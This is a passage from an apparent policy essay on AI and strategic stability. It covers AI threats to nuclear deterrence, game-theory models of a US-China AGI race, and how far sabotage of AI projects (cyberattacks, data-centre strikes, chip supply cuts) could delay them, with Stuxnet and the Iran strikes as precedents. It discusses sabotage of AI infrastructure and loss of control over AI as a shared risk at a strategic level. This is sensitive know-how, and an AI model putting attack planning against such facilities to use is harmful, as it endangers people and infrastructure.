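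Command systems are built to avoid this. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and ground stations. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Better tracking by AI would not help against a bunker whose location is already known. Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. He also considers it the hardest to assess, because the relevant facts are secret and AI will help defenders find flaws too.

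An attacker would probably need to get into the network in advance and remain there undetected. Testing its software on the real network would risk discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon suggests disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks and protecting the necessary radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that a disabled network can recover, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

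Having several channels for sending orders helps only if they fail independently. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent channels will block all five about 59 per cent of the time. If the channels share a flawed component, that figure could be as high as 90 per cent, so copies of the same equipment give less protection than their number suggests.

Some countries have also arranged to retaliate if communications fail completely. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may tell the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Perimeter system, or "dead hand", was meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership was dead. An attacker that cut off all communications might therefore cause the launch it was trying to prevent. The drawback is that an ordinary communications breakdown might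 also cause a launch.

### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect attack. Suppose again that the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and that each target holds one missile. If its defences stop 90 per cent of the missiles that survive, the chance that none gets through rises from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. This is why Pimpale thinks that missile defence makes the scheme viable. But if the only surviving target is a submarine that fires 100 warheads, the same defences will let about ten through. Even defences with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping all 100.

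Present defences fall far short of this. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles. It would stop all 11 about 63 per cent of the time, assuming the interceptors fail independently. Russia and China have hundreds of missiles.

AI could improve missile defence by predicting a missile's path faster, helping to separate warheads from decoys, and helping to design lighter interceptors. But a state needs data on its rival's decoys to train software to recognise them, and the rival can disguise the decoys or run misleading missile tests. The rival can also fire many missiles at once or use hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight.

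Even a perfect shield against missiles might not protect cities. Fearon notes that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American missile defence. These alternatives would preserve deterrence, though few people would feel safer with foreign nuclear weapons hidden in their cities.

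Pimpale thinks AI could overcome the missile-defence problem by changing the relative costs of interceptors and missiles. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, an opponent can defeat the defence by building more missiles. Pimpale expects AI to take over much of the design, testing and administrative work, which could cut the leader's costs tenfold while its rival's stayed the same. The leader might then be able to afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

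This would be difficult, judging by Pimpale's own figures. At the space companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, making products and providing launches accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending. Even if AI eliminated all research and administrative costs, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut their production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that some of this is possible, because the price of a specialised part often reflects design and testing more than materials. But in the example, a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The defence would still lose if cheap decoys worked, or if the rival had good enough AI to cut its own costs.

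### If AI outruns the countermeasures

The case for continued deterrence depends heavily on the defender's ability to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They mention missile defences, advanced drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, but are more concerned about how quickly such a state could make one breakthrough after another. Hendrycks told The Washington Times (2025) that a new missile defence, or "transparent oceans" that let a state find submarines, would be very destabilising.

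Their emphasis on speed is the best reply to Fearon's list of countermeasures. A weaker state has to recognise each new threat and respond in time, perhaps repeatedly. If it has a 90 per cent chance of doing so each time, its chance of answering ten threats in a row is only about 35 per cent. It therefore needs a nearly perfect record over many years to deter an attacker that needs near-perfect performance only on the day it strikes.

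Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if AI advanced faster than states adapted. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or a vast network of underwater sensors, and would have time to prepare. But it might not notice if American software suddenly became much better at analysing data the United States already had. Even then, armed forces would take time to test the new system and change their plans, and political leaders would have to decide to use it.

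Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would take two to five years to build what it needed. In that time, the defender could make many of the simpler changes, such as adding decoys or keeping more submarines at sea, though building new submarines might take longer. The defender would also have time to attack the leader's AI programme, the danger Fearon hopes to rule out.

Pimpale places the scenario in the mid-2030s, assuming AI keeps improving at about its recent rate. Faster progress would bring the date forward, but factories, launches and experiments would still limit how fast the military programme could move.

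### Small advantages in a crisis

Fearon concedes that AI could reduce the damage an attacker expects from retaliation, even if a splendid first strike remains out of reach. He doubts that this would lead many governments to plan a nuclear attack in peacetime, but he sees more danger in an intense crisis, when each side fears that the other will strike.

The earlier comparison of L1 with L2 is then the right test, rather than the attacker's chance of complete success. If a government would lose 100 by being struck first, and AI cut its losses from striking first from 95 to 40, the threshold for attacking would fall from a 95 per cent chance of being struck to a 40 per cent chance. The attack would be far from a splendid first strike, and the government would still suffer terrible losses, but it could prefer this to waiting.

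Nuclear experts disagree about whether L1 could fall this far. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons would make little difference, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the academics are right, L1 stays close to L2 until almost every weapon is gone, but if the supporters of damage limitation are right, every improvement in tracking or missile defence makes a crisis more dangerous. Stability depends on which view leaders hold at the time.

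Steps to protect a second strike can also create danger. Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If AGI disrupts deterrence, they expect the world to become much more dangerous whoever wins, because threatened states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. These states might let more officers order a launch, build systems that launch automatically, or threaten to set off enough bombs on their own territory to cause a nuclear winter. The nuclear winter threat would work even against a perfect missile defence, because no missile would have to reach the enemy.

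Horowitz argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. A state with secure submarines can wait while people check a warning. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders within minutes has more reason to let software interpret the warning, or even to automate the response.

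Some evidence fits this pattern. Russia, which has weaker conventional forces than the United States, is developing Poseidon and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers. The head of the American bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21. Horowitz thinks that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. But he presents this as a prediction that future events will test, and the examples have other possible explanations, such as that autocratic leaders may want machines because they do not trust their soldiers.

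A mistake by such a system could be disastrous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Software trained to recognise a nuclear attack would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there has never been a large one. An officer who trusted the software too much might not question its warning as Petrov did. Horowitz also thinks reliable software could help by detecting a launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think. He expects most armed forces to be cautious, because they want their weapons to work and to remain under their control.

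### What would bring back the problem of the 1950s

To leave a modern nuclear force as exposed as the bombers Wohlstetter studied, AI would have to reveal nearly all the hidden weapons at once, block almost every route for launch orders, or make missile defence cheap and reliable enough to intercept the surviving missiles. Partial success at several of these might be enough. The attacker would also have to be ready before the defender adopted countermeasures, many of which are simple, and its leaders would have to trust an untested plan.

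Those conditions are hard to meet in a deliberate peacetime attack, and Fearon's case is strong there. It is weaker if a single software flaw could disable a country's entire nuclear force, or if AI research sped up so much that the defender's defenses were always out of date.

It would take much less for the fear to return. In the 1950s both sides' forces were exposed, whereas a large lead in AI might expose only the weaker side's. The weaker state would then have reason to put its weapons on quicker alert or automate their launch. The leader would see a higher chance of being attacked, perhaps by mistake, while AI lowered its expected losses from striking first. In the L1/L2 condition, p would rise and the threshold would fall, even though the leader's own forces were perfectly safe.

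## What game-theory models of the race predict

How much a government fears its rival depends on what it expects the rival to do, and the rival is making the same kind of guess. Game theorists study this by listing each side's choices and what each combination of choices is worth to each side. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Four recent models apply this method to AGI or superintelligence. Their results seem to conflict on whether fear of a shared catastrophe can slow a race, though much of the difference comes from their assumptions about the rival.

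### When mutual caution can last

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B for using the technology later. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse to make weapons, and war between great powers.

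Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. One country's payoffs are then as follows.

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does better to match its rival, so mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. This is a coordination game, and the result depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back.

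The change comes when c passes (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here. The loss from a catastrophe therefore only has to exceed what a country expects to gain by accelerating. That gain is smaller than the whole advantage of being first, which is 80, because accelerating alone raises the country's chance of being first by only 25 percentage points. A higher c helps only if the rival is cautious. Against a fast rival, accelerating is better by 20 in both columns, since the country faces the danger either way.

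Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI, so a country can punish cheating by accelerating in all later rounds. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of producing AGI, the head start from cheating is worth only 2, a tenth of 20, before the other country responds. Cheating also brings on a danger that lowers the cheating country's payoff by 10 even in the low-risk case. The agreement therefore holds if both paces are equally profitable in the meantime. It fails once the chance of AGI in each round is above one half, because the head start is then worth more than 10. The same two countries could thus keep an agreement while AGI seemed distant and break it as AGI came close. For the agreement to hold, they would also have to notice cheating quickly.

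### Sabotage as the starting point

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a single game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, each might get 3 if both cooperated, 4 if it alone committed sabotage, 1 if both did, and 0 if it was the only victim.

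Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, because it could support cooperation in the other RAND model. Perhaps the threat of later punishment does not deter a state that expects to win first.

The final version includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others. These could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

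In Root's opening game, both states carry out the sabotage and end up worse off, which is discouraging for supporters of MAIM. But the game doesn't fully test their proposal, because both states move once, at the same time, so neither can make a threat, wait to see whether it works, and attack only if it fails.

### Why the size of the catastrophe can cancel out

The bleakest result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are already racing, and either can deploy AGI at any time. Waiting allows more safety research, which raises s, the chance that the AI is safe. The first state to deploy pays a cost I and gains V if the AI is safe. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. In the simplest version, the state that comes second gains nothing from a safe AI. The payoffs are

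- for deploying first, sV − (1 − s)D − I
- for coming second, −(1 − s)D.

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − s)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying is better whenever V is greater than I/s, however large D is.

A nuclear first strike has a brake that this race lacks. Let V now be the gain from a successful strike, I the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation and s the chance of disarming the rival. Tan assumes that a state that waits keeps the peace, which is worth 0. A strike therefore makes sense only if

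V > (I + (1 − s)D)/s.

If I = 1 and D = 100, a state with an even chance of disarming its rival (s = 0.5) gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than 102. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910. A rival can therefore deter a strike by securing its forces, which lowers s, or by being able to retaliate more destructively, which raises D.

| Chance of success, s | Cost of failure, D | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
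|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 910 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9,010 | 10 |

The larger figures are the values of AGI at which a state would want to deploy it even if no other state was going to. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states there deploy although they expect to lose by it. If AGI is worth 50 and has an even chance of being safe, and D is 100, deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1, or −26, while letting the rival go first is worth −50. At a D of 1,000 the payoffs are −476 and −500, so the state still deploys. If both states had waited until s reached 0.9, with D at 100, the first to deploy could have expected a gain of 34, but neither state can secure that delay alone.

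An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument for general readers, but explains it by saying that governments see certain defeat as worse than a likely catastrophe. In Tan's equations, a government can choose to deploy even if it thinks the catastrophe far worse than defeat, because it expects that if it waits, its rival will run the same risk.

### The price of a pause

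*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause for maximum safety. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that paused has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

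Let P be a state's chance of winning if both choose the same policy, and s the 0.85 chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. The speed gained by racing is B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C > W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

C > sW(eᴮ − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

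For evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the harshest of these cases, a mutual pause is stable if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be at least 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if the other raced. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these figures Trust, because both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable there. They call the range below it Preemption, where both states race, and the range above it Safe Harmony, where both pause. Unequal states can also end up in Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

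A small lead can prevent a pause that equal states could have kept. With C at 2, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, equal states can both pause if they trust each other. If one state would win an equal contest 73 per cent of the time, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, and the frontrunner races in response. If that figure is 88 per cent, the frontrunner can reasonably pause, but the laggard still races and wins about 38 per cent of the time.

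"Pause" has an unusual meaning in this model, because a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. When the two states are equal and σ is 0.1, a pausing state beats a racing rival 18 per cent of the time. A state that stopped all work would have no chance of beating that rival and would face the full 15 per cent risk from it, so no value of C would make stopping worthwhile. If both states stopped, neither would gain anything from superintelligence, and C would have to be about 5.7 rather than 1.6 to keep either from restarting alone.

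A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses this stricter idea of a halt, in which nothing happens if neither side builds. It finds an agreement can be stable if the chance of doom is high enough. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough. But if the rival builds, building is still the better reply, as in Tan's race.

### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

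Tan's result requires each state to be sure that its rival will deploy if it waits. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r, and that otherwise nobody deploys. In the example with V at 50, s at 0.5 and D at 100, the state's expected loss is 50r if it waits and 26 if it deploys, so it waits if r is below 26/50, or 0.52. If D is 1,000, it waits if r is below 476/500, or about 0.95. Under this assumption, a worse disaster makes the state willing to wait even when its rival is much more likely to deploy.

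The L1/L2 condition applies here too, where L1 is the loss from going first and L2 is the loss from letting the rival go first. Tan in effect sets the probability of the rival's move at 1 in the AGI race and at 0 in the nuclear standoff. If a state were certain of a nuclear attack in which it would lose 100, it too would strike first, even with no prize to win, provided it had more than a 1 per cent chance of disarming its enemy. Much of the contrast between the two cases therefore comes from different expectations about the rival.

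The technologies also differ. A state can keep nuclear weapons for retaliation without using them, but Tan believes nobody could retaliate against a rival in control of AGI. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, this part of the argument fails.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues also starts from a different point than Tan's. It begins before either country has committed itself, while Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Both could be right if governments can reach an agreement early but find it much harder once they think the other side has started its final effort. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In most versions of these models, restraint is rational only for a state that expects the other to show restraint too.

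Inspections could provide that confidence for a while. Tan expects a state to slow down and make its AI safer if it can verify that its rival is years from deployment. Near the end of the race, the same information could make a state that is behind speed up, because if it sees that its rival is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system first.

### What second place is worth

Tan proposes a treaty that would give the state in second place a share, f, of the benefits. This raises the value at which a state deploys first from I/s to I/((1 − 2f)s). In the example, a quarter share raises it only from 2 to 4. The second state must receive 49.5 per cent to close the suicide region, because only the small cost of deploying holds the first state back until the shares are almost equal.

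Smaller shares have more effect if the rival might wait. With a quarter share, a state loses about 32 by deploying and about 44 by letting the rival deploy, so the value of r below which it waits rises from 0.52 to 0.74. In the first RAND model, raising B from 20 to 60 halves the value of c at which mutual caution becomes stable. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 has a similar effect on the lower threshold for a superintelligence pause.

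A state that comes second might fare reasonably well even without a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would necessarily gain a decisive strategic advantage. Abraham and colleagues mention that a country could even do better by coming second and benefiting from the leader's work.

On the other hand, a payoff of 0 understates the harm to a country that has lost its independence. If domination by a safe AI had a payoff of −50, letting the rival deploy would have an average payoff of −75, and the country would wait only if r were below 0.35. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows that the harm from losing does not affect whether a halt can be stable, since nobody loses if nobody builds. It does affect how much each side has to trust the other.

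### Whether one state's caution reduces the danger

In Tan's basic race, the harm from a disaster, D, doesn't affect whether a state gains by going first, because both states' AIs are equally likely to be unsafe. But if a government thinks its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance, it expects to gain an extra D × 0.1 by going first. If D is 100, this "saviour premium" is 10, which is enough to make the government deploy even an AI with no economic value. The premium grows in proportion to D, so it is 100 when D is 1,000.

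This is one reason Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would be a useful warning. It might convince both governments that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, and each might then hurry to develop it before a rival it considered less careful. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of American AI companies. A government that thought its rival was the safer developer would hold back, though few governments are likely to think so.

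Abraham and colleagues suggest extending their model so that two careless projects are more dangerous than one, which makes caution more attractive. Suppose the danger lowers payoffs in their game by 30 if one country accelerates and by 60 if both do. A country with a fast rival then gets 10 by remaining cautious and 0 by accelerating, so it should be cautious whatever the rival does. But if the first superintelligence determines the outcome, as assumed in the forum post and the superintelligence model, a second careless project adds danger only if it might finish first.

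A penalty on the state that deploys unsafe AI would have a similar effect, because only that state would pay it. Tan suggests a deposit that a state would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. A deposit of 20, with an even chance of losing it, raises the value needed for deployment from 2 to 22. To make the state count the harm to both sides in full, the deposit would have to be 2D, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if D meant global ruin. The United States and China would also have to accept someone with the power to keep the money.

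### Fear of catastrophe and the option to attack

None of these models measures how likely the rival is to deploy, how dangerous the AI is, or how leaders weigh a catastrophe against defeat. Roussel and colleagues come closest, basing their 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one group of more than 2,700, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. But governments make the decision, and their beliefs may be very different.

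They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how much of an advantage over China or the United States a government would give up. People may also be more worried because they think a catastrophe is more likely, rather than because they think it would be worse, and likelihood and severity have different effects in the models.

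The models also treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces elections every few years, which may lead it to choose policies that make little sense for the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks the same way. A state that overestimates its rival's progress, or assumes its rival doesn't believe in the danger, may race even when the payoffs favour caution.

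Only Root's games let a state attack its rival, so the other models leave out the preventive-war condition. In Tan's race, a laggard that cannot deploy first loses 50 on average from its rival's AI when D is 100. If it could attack, at a loss of 10 and with an even chance of stopping the rival, its expected loss would fall to 35. When D is 1,000, attacking would reduce the expected loss from 500 to 260, a gain of 240 instead of 15. Fear of a catastrophe could therefore give a state a strong reason to attack, even if that fear does nothing to discourage states from deploying.

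## Whether sabotage would stop an AGI programme

A government that attacks a rival's AI programme has to believe that the attack will work and that it can bear the consequences. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on the same belief. But people who say sabotage would "work" may mean that it would end a project or only delay it by some months, and the evidence for delay is much stronger.

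### Delaney's three claims

Delaney, writing for IAPS, estimated a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow American AI. His estimate rested on three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence, it would attack to prevent this, and the United States would back down. He thinks the case for MAIM also supports a recommendation that both countries advance slowly together, each still able to sabotage the other, as the safest likely path.

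Delaney gives reasons to doubt every step. China may not expect to lose its power, because its nuclear weapons might still protect it. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough could take them by surprise. Even if spies found out what a laboratory was building, they could hardly predict how it would change the balance of power.

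Even a frightened China might not attack. Its leaders could fear American retaliation, especially if Washington had publicly committed to it. They might prefer to keep up by stealing American models, although with fewer chips they might be unable to compete even with the same models. Governments are used to cyberattacks, but missile strikes on another country's civilian AI companies would break a strong taboo.

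The United States might also refuse to back down. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. They might also see concessions as weakness, or the attacks might do too little damage to make them stop.

Delaney's forecast is only for a slowdown of at least six months. That would not keep the United States from superintelligence unless it responded to the sabotage by choosing to stop.

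### Why a programme looks easy to stop

Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer could also lose a great deal at one site. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. One new campus in Louisiana will cost $6 billion, and the company's plans for that state in 2026 total about $18 billion. A developer can't move a campus like this out of danger. But the same figures show that Amazon is building in many places, so losing one campus would not leave it without computers. How vulnerable an AGI project is depends on how many of these sites it needs at once.

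Barnett and Scher of MIRI write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes such projects easy to detect and sabotage. They warn that this could change. If a developer could reach a dangerous capability with a little extra training of an existing model, rivals would have little warning and few good targets.

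Sabotage can also do harm without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American model, or simply claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces, and would lose much of the military advantage it was racing for.

### What would survive

In their critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to another. The developer might also spread the training over many sites or put the computers underground. Cyberattacks alone might not be enough to stop the programme.

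MIRI's Abecassis explains why a cyberattack might set a project back only slightly. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training ended. They could then return to a saved copy of the model and lose only the work done after it was saved. Software that damaged the chips themselves would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different operators, and staff could turn off the power if they noticed it.

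| Target of the attack | What the project may lose | What probably survives |
|---|---|---|
| Software and networks | Recent training progress, trust in the model, some hardware | Saved copies and most of the chips |
| Buildings and power | Chips, electricity, data stored only at that site | Copies and chips elsewhere, and the staff's knowledge |
| Chip supply | Replacements and future growth | Chips already in use |
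| People | Experience and leadership | Written research, code and trained models |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation believable, and conclude that MAIM clearly fails four of them and may fail the other three. One of those three is high confidence that the response will succeed. They argue that a state cannot convincingly threaten an attack if it isn't sure the attack would work. The state also has to fear nuclear retaliation, even for a cyberattack.

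A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that states can now severely disrupt any large AI project as it approaches superintelligence. The defender also counted stealing a model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between two countries. Including theft makes sabotage easier to achieve but changes what the threat can accomplish, since superintelligence would still arrive and more than one state would have it.

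### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel provides some direct evidence of what happens when a state attacks large data centres. In early March, Iranian drones hit several data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Haranas, the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American armed forces.

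Six months later, AWS's whole Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Several of its "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are supposed to back each other up, were damaged. AWS said in mid-September that it could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It was replacing equipment there and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no date for full service. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that backups within one region are not enough if an attacker can hit several facilities there.

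AWS said that most customers had nevertheless resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. The attack therefore disabled the buildings for much longer than it disabled most of the businesses that used them.

An AGI project could keep copies of its models abroad at little cost, but unlike an ordinary AWS customer, it would need a great many spare chips in suitable places to continue a large training run. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. A government that thought its survival was at stake could take chips from commercial users, but moving the work would still take time.

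An attack can also lead a state to put its data centres where they are harder to hit. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering underground data centres after the strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja think the size and heat of frontier data centres make this difficult, but a government that has already lost some may be willing to pay much more to do it.

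### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

Iran's nuclear programme has suffered a cyberattack and heavy bombing. Stuxnet, malicious software generally attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at the Natanz plant. In its first assessment, the Institute for Science and International Security (2010) judged that Stuxnet might have set back the plant "at least for a while".

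A later report by the same institute, quoted in Iran Times, found that Iran had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months. Stuxnet had delayed the work at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion, but it had not stopped the programme or even delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet affected about 11 per cent of the vulnerable centrifuges.

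Ivanka Barzashka's 2013 paper *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* found no sign in Iran's enrichment figures that Stuxnet had caused a setback. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she thought Stuxnet had, on balance, helped Iran if it wanted a bomb, because it had made Iranian officials more careful about protecting their plants.

Barzashka admitted that enrichment might have grown even faster without Stuxnet, so its growth does not rule out a delay. The estimates range from no visible setback to a delay of some months at one plant, neither of which is close to stopping the programme.

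### What the bombing achieved

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Estimates of the delay varied enormously:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of the 2025 strikes |
|---|---|
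| Early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of a few months |
| US intelligence estimates reported in 2026 | Time needed to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of "many years" |

President Trump rejected the early American assessment of the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported. A Pentagon spokesman later said the attack had probably delayed the programme by closer to two years than one (Washington Examiner, *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*). The longest estimates came from the governments that had just carried out the attack and had reason to call it a success (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike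 Iran's Nuclear Program*).

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Iran might need years to rebuild its plants but much less time to make one bomb from the uranium it already had. When the bombing began, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs, and inspectors have not been able to confirm where it is.

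The intelligence estimates in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* imply that the strikes added roughly six months. They describe how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so they do not predict when it will have one. In May 2026 the estimate was still nine months to a year, despite two months of new fighting. American attacks had focused mainly on other military targets, and few easy nuclear targets remained. Officials were considering dangerous ground raids to seize the uranium. By September the Pentagon was hurrying to test bombs that might reach deeper than those it had used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

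An AGI project's chips and trained models are a little like Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium. The models, like the uranium, can survive an attack that destroys the machines that made them. Soldiers could in principle carry away the uranium, but an attacker could never be sure of finding every copy of a model. However, a half-finished model still needs a great deal of computing, so its owner may be further from success than a country with nearly weapons-grade uranium.

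Israel has also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that the killings had made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. AI research also depends on researchers' practical experience, but it would depend on it less during an intelligence recursion, when AI systems did most of the research. That is when a rival would most want to stop the programme.

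### From damage to delay

A simple model shows how the loss of chips turns into lost time. Suppose that a project needs six more months of work on all its chips. An attack destroys a share f of them, the rest keep working, and after B months the developer replaces everything it lost. If the surviving chips cannot finish the job before the replacements arrive, the delay is

f × B.

If they can, the delay is 6f/(1 − f) months.

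| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if replacement takes 12 months | Delay if replacement takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 18 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 32 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 36 months |

An attacker that destroys half the chips gains nothing by also disrupting the supply of new ones, because the surviving chips finish the work before replacements would make a difference. If it destroys nearly all of them, the length of the delay depends largely on the supply of new chips. Even complete destruction delays the project only until the developer has rebuilt, unless the attacker strikes again or the developer gives up.

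The model may understate the damage, because surviving chips at scattered sites may be much less useful than the same number in one place. It also leaves out improvements in the developer's methods, which would speed recovery. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every six months, then after 20 months the surviving tenth of a project's chips would be as productive as all of them were before the attack. But researchers need computers to develop better methods, so the attack would probably slow this progress too.

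### Whether a rival could keep doing it

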